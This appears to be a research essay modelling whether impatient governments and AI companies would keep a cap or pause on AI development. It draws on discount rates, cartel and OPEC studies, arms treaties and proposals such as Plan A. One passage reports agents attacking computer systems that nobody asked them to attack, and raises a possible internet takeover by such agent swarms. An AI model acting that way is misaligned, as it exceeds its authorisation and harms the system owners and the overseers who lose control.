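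Bond prices have often moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues would predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which a crowdsourced forecast of AGI's arrival moved earlier.

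In a standard model, the average release would mean that investors lowered either their growth forecast by 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations compatible with higher growth. AI might shift wealth towards people who save more, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they cannot tell from their data what investors expect it to do.

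The result also depends on which models a researcher includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found the same fall in yields around releases from the leading labs, but a rise of roughly 0.1 points around the median release of a model that anyone could download. With both kinds included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Investment spending suggests higher expectations than interest rates do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. However, this spending reflects the beliefs of only a few companies, not of the millions of savers whose beliefs are reflected in bond yields.

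Interest rates are weak evidence of a low h for someone judging a cap, because they might not respond to decisive AI that gave one country a military advantage without speeding up growth or killing anyone. A signatory also acts on its own beliefs, and a finance ministry that trusts bond prices may disagree with an AI company that trusts Hassabis. If an analyst takes r from the bond market, r may already include part of h, so adding the full hazard would double-count some of the risk.

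### Whether short timelines weaken or strengthen restraint

The pessimistic case rests on the final value of being ahead. If a lead would last forever, a signatory that expects decisive AI next year loses little by breaching and giving up later years of cooperation. It also has more to fear from a rival's secret breach, because it may have no time to respond. In Root's model of the United States and China, weapons made possible by AI could add a reason to strike first. A signatory that accepts a forecast such as Legg's also has less time to set up inspections, and without them a breach is likely to go undetected for longer.

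Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from similar timelines. He writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn much more in an extra year. In the terms used here, the benefit of mutual restraint has risen because dangerous AI is close.

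Amodei also thinks the dangers of racing have become easier to see. He says he changed his mind in 2026 because progress had accelerated since the summer, driven by AI's contribution to its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. A signatory that shared this fear would assign lower final values to both breaching and racing.

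The timing of events in 2026 fits his view. Forecasts moved earlier between January and April, and the employees' statement and the rival chief executives' endorsements followed in July and September. But the agents' attacks may have mattered more than any forecast. Short timelines may make people more willing to call for a cap but also make the cap harder to keep.

The nearness of decisive AI also affects leaders who care only about their time in office. A leader with two years left has about a 5% chance of still being in office when decisive AI arrives if the superforecasters are right, 43% on Hassabis's forecast and 85% on Legg's. At 5%, the leader can leave the consequences of a race to a successor. At 85%, the leader will probably face them, which makes a breach less attractive if it risks disaster and more attractive if it seems likely to bring a safe victory.

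## Combining the estimates and checking them against past agreements

Suppose two governments and two AI companies sign a cap. One government is a democracy that elects a president every four years, and the other is an autocracy with a long-serving ruler. One company has enough cash to last for years, and the other would have to raise more money while the cap limited its revenue. The numbers in this example are illustrative, but most are close to the estimates already given.

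Each signatory has the standard payoffs of T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1. Decisive AI has a final value of 20 for a signatory that is secretly ahead when it arrives, 10 if everyone is complying and 5 if everyone is racing. The detection lag, including the time the others need to get back to full speed, is six months.

### Four signatories, one cap

| Yearly rate | Democracy | Autocracy | Cash-rich company | Cash-poor company |
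|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base discount rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Hazard that its own next leader ends the cap | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hazard that any of the four ends the cap | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Arrival hazard of decisive AI, as it sees it | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Effective discount rate (ρ) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Financing hazard, only under the cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
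| Longest tolerable lag | 18.6 months | 22.7 months | 9.4 months | 7.4 months |

If one signatory drops out, the others resume racing. Each therefore faces the combined reversal hazard of all four, which is 0.24 a year. Adding the base rate and the arrival hazard to this figure gives ρ. Adding signatories to a cap raises ρ for everyone, because more leaders might end the agreement.

For the democracy, ρ is 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.39. Its yearly payoffs, including the chance of decisive AI, are 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 for breaching, 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 for complying and 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 for racing. The threshold is (7−4)/(7−1.5) = 0.545, and the longest tolerable lag is −ln(0.545)/0.39, or 1.55 years.

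The calculation for the cash-poor company needs an extra step. With an arrival hazard of 0.3, its yearly payoffs are 11, 6 and 2.5. A race from the start would be worth 2.5/(0.14+0.30) = 5.68. Keeping the cap is worth (6 + 0.24 × 5.68)/(0.68+0.06) = 9.95, which allows for the chance that the cap collapses into a race or that the company runs out of money first. A 6% yearly risk of losing 9.95 lowers the yearly payoff for complying by about 0.6, from 6 to 5.4. The threshold is then (11−5.4)/(11−2.5) = 0.66, and the longest tolerable lag is 0.61 years.

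All four signatories can tolerate a six-month lag, so the cap passes. The cash-poor company has the smallest margin, only six weeks. Both companies have much smaller margins than either government, mainly because they expect decisive AI sooner. The example leaves out any fine that a government might impose on a company for breaching. Such a fine would lower T and give the companies more room.

### Which inputs change the verdict

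The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the longest lag that the cash-poor company could tolerate.

| Change | Longest lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 months | Holds |
| Investors require 30% a year instead of 15% (base rate 0.26) | 6.5 months | Holds |
| The democracy joins by executive order instead of treaty (its reversal hazard is 0.33) | 5.9 months | Just fails |
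| The company's bills fall due sooner (financing hazard 0.20) | 4.3 months | Fails |
| The company accepts Legg's forecast (arrival hazard 0.95) | 3.7 months | Fails |
| The company accepts the superforecasters' forecast (arrival hazard 0.025) | 12.4 months | Holds |
| It values a secret lead at 30 instead of 20 | 5.1 months | Fails |
| It values a secret lead at 8, because it fears a disaster | 15.8 months | Holds |

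The result depends most on beliefs about decisive AI, which can move it a long way in either direction, and least on the discount rate that investors require, which is the easiest input to look up. The conclusion changes if the company's arrival hazard rises above about 0.45 (an average wait of 2.2 years instead of 3.3) or if the financing hazard rises above about 0.11.

The executive order shows how one signatory's weakness can lead another to breach. The democracy would still comply, but the cash-poor company, which might be based in another country, would have less reason to protect a cap that the next president could cancel.

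Changes that are harmless alone can also make the cap fail when combined. A financing hazard of 0.10 alone gives the company a limit of 6.3 months, and a required return of 30% alone gives it 6.5. Together they reduce the limit to 5.8 months, and the cap fails. With a margin this thin, an analyst should report that the cap is close to failing and say which changes in the inputs would make it fail.

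### How common errors distort the answer

An analyst who counts one hazard twice will make a signatory look too impatient and may reject a workable cap. Suppose the democracy's president cares only about what happens while they are in office and has a 0.17 hazard of losing office. The other three signatories' reversal hazards add up to 0.10, so the president's ρ is 0.05 + 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.42, and the longest tolerable lag is about 17 months. Adding the 0.14 chance that a successor ends the cap would reduce this to 13 months, but the 0.17 already discounts everything that happens under a successor. The 30% return in the table would also cause double counting if it already allowed for the risk of failure. An analyst can avoid this error by writing down the event behind each hazard and checking whether any two are the same.

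Putting a hazard in the wrong place can also lead an analyst to approve a cap that will fail. If the cash-poor company's financing hazard is 0.20 and exists only under the cap, the limit is 4.3 months. An analyst who added 0.20 to ρ instead would get 7.2 months.

Using a country's discount rate for its leader hides the dates when a breach is most likely. At the democracy's ρ, the cap looks safe all year round, with a limit of almost 19 months. But a president who cannot run again and cares only about their time in office would prefer to breach during roughly the last 14 months of the term, because too little time would remain for the punishment to outweigh the gain. If an estimate for a democracy is the same in every month of the electoral cycle, the analyst has probably made this mistake.

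An estimate that adds the hazard of decisive AI to ρ should also include the final values. For the cash-rich company, the limit is then 9 months if a secret lead is worth 20 and 22 months if it is worth 8. Leaving out the final values treats decisive AI as pure discounting and gives a limit of ln 2/0.68, or about 12 months, whatever the company thinks decisive AI would bring. It also implies that shorter timelines always weaken the cap, so an analyst who made this mistake could never find that fear of decisive AI was sustaining a cap.

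All four signatories passed the test, but it assumed that each was certain the others would comply, so the result shows that the agreement can be sustained, not that it will be. Suppose that complying while another signatory races is worth 0 a year, and that being overtaken has a final value of 0. For the cash-poor company, complying is then worth 0.67 more than breaching if everyone else complies, but 1.06 less if somebody is already racing. It should therefore comply only if it is at least 1.06/(1.06+0.67), or 61%, confident that the others will comply. The same calculation gives thresholds of 41% for the cash-rich company, 15% for the democracy and 11% for the autocracy.

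The 61% is the probability that all three other signatories comply. If the company treated their compliance as independent, it would have to be about 85% sure that each one would comply. The cap in the example could therefore hold, but few rivals trust each other that much, so a forecast that it will hold would need separate evidence of trust.

### Impatience and the breakup of cartels

Price-fixing cartels offer a partial check on this kind of assessment because their members agree to hold back, each could gain by secretly undercutting the rest, and no court will enforce an illegal agreement. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average and gave 654 cartel-years of data.

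Levenstein and Suslow estimated how various conditions changed a cartel's hazard of breaking up, and they separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that died a "natural death". They counted a breakup as a natural death if a member had applied for amnesty, because that member had decided to leave. To measure impatience, they identified the financially weakest member of each cartel in each year and checked whether its income covered its interest payments.

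When it did not, the hazard of a natural death was 3.4 times as high. That would roughly raise the chance of a breakup from about 5% a year to about 18%. The estimate is imprecise because so few members were in such trouble, accounting for about 4% of the observations, or some 20 cartel-years. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a 1.2-fold to a nearly tenfold increase.

The interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills made no detectable difference, which is roughly what the lag formula would predict. With the standard payoffs, a rise in ρ from 0.04 to 0.08 reduces the longest tolerable lag from 17 years to 9, which is still much longer than the few months between firms' checks on one another's sales. A firm that may not survive the year has a far higher ρ. The result therefore supports emphasizing the least patient signatory, and emphasizing the risk of running out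 of money more than the ordinary cost of capital.

*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), however, shows the reverse pattern. It covers 247 US cartels from cases that the Justice Department brought between 1961 and 2013, with 1,392 cartel-years of data. Each extra percentage point on the real ten-year interest rate went with an 8% higher hazard of a cartel breaking up (95% confidence interval 1% to 15%), so a five-point rise would correspond to a hazard about 47% higher. Neither measure of financial distress had a significant effect.

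Levenstein and Suslow suggest several reasons for the difference. Interest rates varied much more over the longer period, which makes any effect easier to see. Most of the US cartels consisted of private firms that publish no accounts, so the distress measures cover listed companies in the same industry and may not reflect the members' own finances. Prosecutors also ended many of these cartels, and the data do not record which ones.

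The last problem also affects the interest-rate result. Real rates were high for much of the 1980s, and the authorities broke up many local cartels in that decade, so enforcement could explain some of the apparent effect of impatience. The earlier study covers few cases, but its finding about distress is more useful here because it has better data on the firms and on why each cartel ended. Both studies link impatience to shorter-lived agreements, but they differ on which kind of impatience matters.

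Other findings from the international cartels are relevant to designing the assessment. In a third of them, members had agreed in advance how to compensate one another when sales differed from the plan, usually by having a firm that had sold too much buy from those that had sold too little. The hazard of a natural death was about 86% lower for cartels with such an agreement. It was about four times as high for cartels that punished a member as for those that did not. Levenstein and Suslow think cartels that punish are often already divided over prices or market shares, so punishment probably did not cause most of these breakups. They also think nearly all cartels rely on the threat of retaliation without having to use it.

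Only six cartels ended mainly because of cheating, and many others continued for years despite some cheating. Seven broke up mainly because outsiders grew too large. For instance, Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up in 1994. An assessment that covers only the signatories would miss this danger. In the example, a capable developer outside the cap would lower C for all four signatories, however patient they were.

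### Impatience and bargaining in OPEC

The studies of cartels treat impatience as a cause of breakdown, but it can also change the terms of a deal that survives. In *Rewarding Impatience*, Blaydes (2004) examined this in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members set quotas on each member's oil production. In Blaydes's model, states first bargain over how to divide the gains from cooperation, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the bargain.

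Patience is usually an advantage in bargaining because a patient negotiator can hold out for a better offer. Blaydes shows that the need to enforce a deal later can reverse this. A deal is useless to the patient side if the impatient side will break it, so the patient side has to offer more. The payments calculated earlier between unequally patient signatories follow the same logic.

The advantage has a limit. In that example, the signatory with a δ of 0.7 could give up at most 3.8 of the 6 a year that mutual restraint yields before it would prefer to breach. That is enough to keep a partner in the agreement only if the partner's δ is at least 0.3.

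Blaydes tested the model on the oil production of OPEC members and concluded that the organisation allows relatively poor, populous and unstable countries to overproduce. These are the members one would expect to discount the future most. But the size of the effect is in dispute. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on ‘Rewarding Impatience’*, identified computer-related errors in the statistics, corrected them, and re-estimated the results with controls for fixed differences between countries. Blaydes (2006), in *‘Rewarding Impatience’ Revisited*, answered that the criticism concerned only the statistical test at the end of the original article. The model does not depend on the disputed statistics, but an analyst should not take an effect size from them.

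It is also doubtful that the overproduction was a concession. Between 1982 and 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time, and its nine main members produced an average of 10% more than their quotas. Changes in quotas accounted for less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in these members' production. Poor countries may simply have pumped the oil they needed to sell, while richer ones with large reserves had their own reasons to save some for later. Economists still disagree about whether OPEC restrains its members at all, partly because it is hard to distinguish collusion from competition with the usual statistical tests.

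Griffin and Xiong, in *The Incentive to Cheat*, calculated what OPEC members would gain from different strategies, allowing for their different discount rates. They found that the finite supply of oil substantially weakens the incentive to cheat, presumably because a barrel sold today cannot be sold later at a higher price. An AI developer that breaches a cap uses up no comparable resource, and its new model may help it build the next one.

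### How much of this carries over to AI

Cartels resemble the hypothetical cap in several respects. The international cartels had seven members on average, most operated in industries that a few large firms dominated, and about four-fifths exchanged data so that members could monitor one another. Some hired outside auditors to certify their sales. Like the signatories to a cap, cartel members had to decide whether to trust rivals whose conduct they could only partly observe.

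Some of the main differences between cartels and an AI cap would make the cap harder to keep, and others would make it easier. A firm that secretly cuts its prices can win customers for a while, but its rivals can usually win them back. A secret lead in AI might last, which makes a breach more tempting and a small breach harder to forgive. But governments try to destroy cartels, while they would probably try to preserve an AI cap. Overcharging customers also creates no danger for the cartel, whereas a shared fear of disaster could hold an AI cap together after a cartel with equally impatient members had collapsed.

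Selection is a further problem. Both studies by Levenstein and Suslow include only cartels that prosecutors caught, so the data leave out firms that were too impatient to reach an agreement and most cartels that failed within months. The estimates therefore describe how impatience affects agreements promising enough to begin, and may understate how often it prevents agreement.

Multiplying an AI company's hazard by 3.4 because it is losing money would therefore be a mistake. Many young technology companies cannot cover their interest payments from income but have years of investors' cash in the bank. The finding still justifies looking closely at the signatory nearest to running out of money, as the worked example does. The evidence on compensation also applies fairly well to AI developers, provided they can find something to trade, because it concerns the incentives of rivals who cannot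 go to court.

Records of AI agreements would provide a better test, but there are no caps to study yet. Researchers could start with lesser promises, such as companies' scaling policies and the White House accord. For each promise, they would need the date it began, what it required, when anyone first broke or weakened it, when the others found out and how they responded. They would also need each signatory's position at regular intervals, including its cash reserves, the time until its next change of leader and its published forecasts of advanced AI. They should include failed negotiations too, because leaving them out would repeat the selection problem in the cartel data.

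Such a record would take a long time to become informative. Even if half the observations came from impatient signatories, it would need about 21 breakdowns to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 3.4-fold one, according to a standard sample-size formula. A handful of caps between the same few companies and governments will not produce that many, and each company's promises are too closely related to count as separate cases.

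Analysts can learn more from a few cases if they commit to their predictions beforehand. The accord's deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 provide an early opportunity. Its six signatories differ in their finances and leadership, so an analyst could estimate each one's time horizon now and predict which will be late. This would be a weak test, since hiring an auditor costs little and a signatory may miss a deadline because of paperwork. A promise that cost the signatories revenue, and that outsiders could check, would test the estimates much better.

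## Choosing a length and terms that impatient signatories will keep

A cap can end on a fixed date, continue until someone leaves, or run for a short term that the signatories keep renewing. A fixed date creates a period near the end when breaching pays. With the standard payoffs (T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1), a signatory that breaches gains 2 a year until the others respond, then loses 2 a year until the date when the cap would have ended anyway. If it doesn't discount at all, it gains from breaching once the remaining term is less than twice the detection lag. With discounting, it gains once the remaining term, R, is short enough that

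e^(−ρR) > 2e^(−ρL) − 1

The table shows how long this final period lasts:

| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 4.0 months | 12.5 months |
| 0.39 | 4.1 months | 13.5 months |
| 0.68 | 4.3 months | 15.2 months |

The final period is almost as long for patient signatories as for impatient ones, so only faster detection shortens it much. Other signatories can foresee a breach in this period and, by backward induction, may start racing even earlier.

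Signatories can avoid the problem by renewing before the final period begins. With a six-month lag, they could sign for two years and extend the term by six months every six months, so that at least 18 months always remained. But the cap could end at each renewal. If 5% of renewals failed, two renewals a year would add about 0.10 to every signatory's ρ. Automatic extension reduces this risk because the cap then stays in place if a legislature is deadlocked or a leader is distracted.

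An open-ended cap has no final period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. The paper accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Governments may be reluctant to accept these losses and risks indefinitely when they don't know who will benefit most.

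The political scientist Barbara Koremenos models this reluctance in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In her model, the less certain states are about how an agreement will divide the gains, the more likely they are to limit its length and plan to renegotiate. Her later study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found support for a similar prediction in a random sample of international agreements. In the 1962 coffee agreement, for example, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term with renegotiation let both groups sign.

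Either side can usually leave an open-ended agreement, and may do so once it learns that the other benefits more. In a model by Bowen, such agreements can end too early or last too long, and vague terms prolong them by making this slower to learn. But vague terms would be a poor way to prolong an AI cap, because they would also make breaches harder to identify.

### How two arms treaties ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined a fixed term with automatic continuation. It limited the battleship fleets of five powers until at least 31 December 1936, and would then have stayed in force until two years after any of them gave notice. Japan, which resented being held to three-fifths of the American and British tonnage, gave notice on 29 December 1934. Its designers were already working on battleships far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Britain began building two battleships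 within that limit on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

The signatories prepared to leave, but the main limits on battleships largely held for the two years after Japan gave notice. A battleship took several years to build in a shipyard that other countries could watch, so starting a few months early gained little. AI developers could prepare less visibly, by refining training methods or stockpiling chips, and might have a stronger model within months of a cap ending.

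New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments could extend its ten-year term only once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021, two days before it would have expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. That October, a congressional commission urged the United States to prepare to deploy more warheads. The US government later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

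New START's limits mostly held after inspections stopped, and the inspections stopped for reasons unrelated to the expiry date. Japan objected to the naval treaty's ratio, so it might have left even without a convenient date for doing so. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that a known end date causes early breaches. They are better evidence that signatories start preparing about two or three years before the end, which under a five-year cap would be only two or three years after it began.

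### Why a long pause becomes harder to keep

Even a pause with no end date may grow harder to keep, because computing power continues to accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both pause, but computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumes after a year, it has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader's visible advantage hasn't changed, but the leader has less time to notice the violation and respond.

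Gan's illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and N = 1. With no discounting, a signatory complies if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T−C)/(T−N) = 0.7/2.2, or 32%, as in the basic formula. As the time available to catch a violation shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more intensive and costly monitoring. Each country gains C−N = 1.5 from mutual restraint and will not spend more than that on monitoring. In the example, this limit allows enough monitoring only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

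| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

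The model applies only until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, and it does not predict a breakdown at that point. After that, a secret project could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan's dates leave out discounting, which would bring them forward because a late discovery matters less to an impatient signatory. Treating the payoffs as yearly flows, as in the earlier formulas, gives the condition

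m/(m+ρ) × (1 − e^(−(m+ρ)w)) ≥ (T−C)/(T−N)

Here m is the rate at which monitoring would discover a breach and w is the time needed to catch up. At the highest m that the countries will pay for, about 0.67 a year, the results are:

| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Catch-up time needed | Last sustainable month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 0.14 | 7.2 months | About 17.5 |
| 0.39 | 8.0 months | About 14.5 |
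| 0.68 | 9.2 months | About 10 |

These dates are no more reliable than the payoffs used to calculate them, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the main values. The model also treats each review of the pause separately. If signatories expected to renew the pause repeatedly, they would have more to lose from a breach, and the pause might last longer. Deterrence in the model is also modest, since a country that breached at the threshold would escape timely detection 68% of the time.

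Greater danger does not always extend a pause. In the scenario Gan uses to calibrate the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the countries' payoffs reflect that risk, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than resume racing, so its threat to punish a breach isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the pause is then sustainable only until month 10.4.

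### Five years or ninety days

The longest detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommended to governments in *AI 2040* (July 2026). In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI advance up to a limit that they raise together, pause from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts, and then resume. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that it would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

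Plan A limits the length of its deal because the deal probably wouldn't last, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the plan. He argues that arms treaties eventually collapse, and that better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5% of existing chips. A secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the plan's estimates, so the signatories should finish what they want to do before then. According to the plan, a complete halt could collapse within about ten years.

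A five-year pause would be more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example, which is sustainable for 18.9 months. Plan A would make some of the model's inputs more favourable to a long pause. If inspectors controlled all new chips, a secret project's computing power would not keep doubling. But the plan also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which would narrow the gap between the two countries, and in Gan's model a narrower gap leaves rivals less time to respond. Whether the pause could last five years therefore depends heavily on control of the chip supply.

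A pause of 60 to 90 days, not much longer than the six-week training delay that Amodei announced, avoids most of this problem. Gan's follower needs a year to catch up, and the leader would resume long before then. But competing American companies are much closer together. By Gan's formula, a rival with the same computing power that began two months behind could catch up in secret within about 54 days. A 90-day pause would be safe only if the rival began at least three and a half months behind.

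Short pauses also leave little time to punish a breach. If the other signatories need six months to respond, a 90-day pause will end before they can, so signatories would keep it only if they had little to gain from a breach or wanted to agree on another pause later. A series of such pauses could build trust and test inspections with little sacrifice, but each one would give researchers only a few weeks to improve safety.

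### Faster reporting and embedded evaluators

Drafters can add terms that make a cap of any length easier for impatient signatories to keep. Faster reporting shortens the lag L, and evaluators inside a company do the same while also raising the chance of catching a breach. In the four-signatory example, the cash-poor company could tolerate a lag of 7.4 months, and the least favourable single change reduced that to 3.7. If the lag were cut from six months to three, the company would still have reason to keep the cap under any single change in that table, including a switch to Legg's forecast.

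Verification hardware may be fairly cheap. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the plan's initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion, or perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The greater drawback is that inspections can expose secrets. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) recounts how the Soviet Union rejected on-site nuclear inspections because it expected the inspectors to spy. An evaluator with an employee's access could likewise learn training methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

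Embedded evaluators fail if their findings don't reach the other signatories, or reach them too late. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when it plans to breach a cap. The cap could address this by treating removing an evaluator as a breach. Evaluators also can't inspect a site they don't know about, so a cap needs records of where chips go as well.

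Another option is to choose a limit that rivals can check without entering each other's buildings. Under the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, each side could detect the other's tests from a distance and resume its own in response. A ban on all tests failed partly because the two sides disagreed over inspections. For AI, the number of chips in large data centres is easier to check from outside than the capabilities of an unreleased model. But a limit on chips restrains capabilities less reliably, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same hardware.

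### Early benefits and forfeitable deposits

Paying signatories while they comply raises C. An extra 0.5 a year for each would raise C from 3 to 3.5 and, at a ρ of 0.7, increase the longest tolerable lag from 12 months to 17. Such payments also help against present bias. With a β of 0.7, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.59 to 0.46, partly because the signatory receives some of the reward immediately.

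The money should arrive in instalments that depend on inspections, like the payments between unequally patient signatories. Signatories could also benefit from the technology itself. Under Plan A, the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Other countries would receive data centres and a share of the wealth from AI.

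Early benefits in the form of computing power can make a later breach more dangerous. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Larsen sees this as a main drawback of building more data centres under the plan. If the deal collapsed and the data centres survived, AI research would advance faster than it would have without them. Offering money or access to existing models instead would avoid that problem, although someone would have to pay for it.

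A deposit instead imposes a loss after a breach. If a signatory forfeits an amount D when the others respond, the condition for complying becomes

e^(−ρL) ≥ (T−C)/(T−N+ρD)

The discount rate multiplies D because the signatory loses the whole deposit at once, while the losses from racing accumulate over many years that an impatient signatory barely counts. Deposits therefore help impatient signatories most. The table uses a deposit of 4, equal to two years of the difference between restraint and racing:

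| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Longest lag without a deposit | Longest lag with a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 13 months |

A deposit also ties up capital. If a company could earn 15% on the money but the deposit account paid 4%, it would lose 0.44 a year, reducing the limit in the middle row from 21 months to about 18. That is still an improvement, but a company close to running out of cash might not survive long enough to benefit.

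Plan A uses data centres as deposits, which their owners can keep using. It calls the arrangement "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada, where the United States could easily seize them, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where China could do the same. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its computing equipment there to stop the other from taking it. Losing this equipment would lower N for both countries and slow the race that followed.

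The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies several ways this could fail. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a breach had occurred. A country whose economy depended less on AI might trigger the destruction deliberately, and each side might fear an unstable leader on the other side. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation and invited proposals for better institutions.

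These objections are serious because the risk of losing a deposit unfairly also makes complying less attractive. A 5% yearly chance of wrongly losing a deposit of 4 means an expected loss of 0.2 a year, and a country that lost its data centres could lose much more. Smaller deposits, which a neutral panel could take in stages, would deter less but would also reduce the harm from mistakes.

### Laws and notice periods that bind successors

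Laws mainly reduce the hazard that a new leader will end the cap. In the earlier estimates for the United States, replacing an executive order with a treaty or a law reduced this hazard from 0.33 a year to 0.14. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt's model of talks under the threat of electoral defeat, begins with agreements that a successor might not honour, such as the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal. The US Senate had not approved either one as a treaty.

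Three proposals in Congress could provide part of a legal basis for a cap, although none had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that each would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028, shortly before the presidential election. A delayed start makes it easier for a government to bind its successor, as in the earlier model of treaties as self-commitment, but the successor could repeal the law before anyone has come to rely on it.

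Even a treaty may not bind a president, because US presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO in December 2023 with a law that requires either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new act of Congress before a president can leave. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI cap, although the courts have not ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

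This approach reduces flexibility, which could be dangerous if the cap is badly designed. It could also bind one side more tightly than the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI treaties because US courts would enforce them at home while Chinese officials would be free to cheat. They state this as fact, and China's intentions are hard to establish, but the asymmetry is real. If a president cannot legally breach the cap, China can be more confident that the United States will comply. China's courts cannot offer the same assurance in return, so the United States would need stronger inspections to compensate.

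A notice period lets the other signatories prepare before one leaves. It should be at least as long as they need to return their programmes to full speed, so that they receive N when the cap ends rather than the worse payoff from complying while a rival races. New START required three months' notice, the 1972 treaty on missile defences required six and the naval treaty required two years. But a long notice period has a known last day, which tempts signatories to breach early, as any fixed end does. If the lag is two months, a signatory that knows the cap will end may breach about four months beforehand, so a notice period of four to six months seems a reasonable compromise.

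A notice period mainly helps when a new government wants to leave openly, and it reduces the harm to everyone else. It does nothing to stop a signatory that intends to cheat in secret.

### Who controls the company

A company could let people with longer horizons than its chief executive decide whether to breach the agreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and were to gain the power to elect most of its board, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

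Such a trust reduces the base discount rate but leaves other hazards unchanged. Suppose trustees with a rate of 0.05 replaced a short-sighted chief executive with a rate of 0.31. If the cap also faced a hazard of 0.24 from changes of leader and 0.30 from decisive AI, ρ would fall only from 0.85 to 0.59. If we ignore the final values of decisive AI, the longest tolerable lag would rise from about 10 months to 14. The company's share price might fall because investors would have less control.

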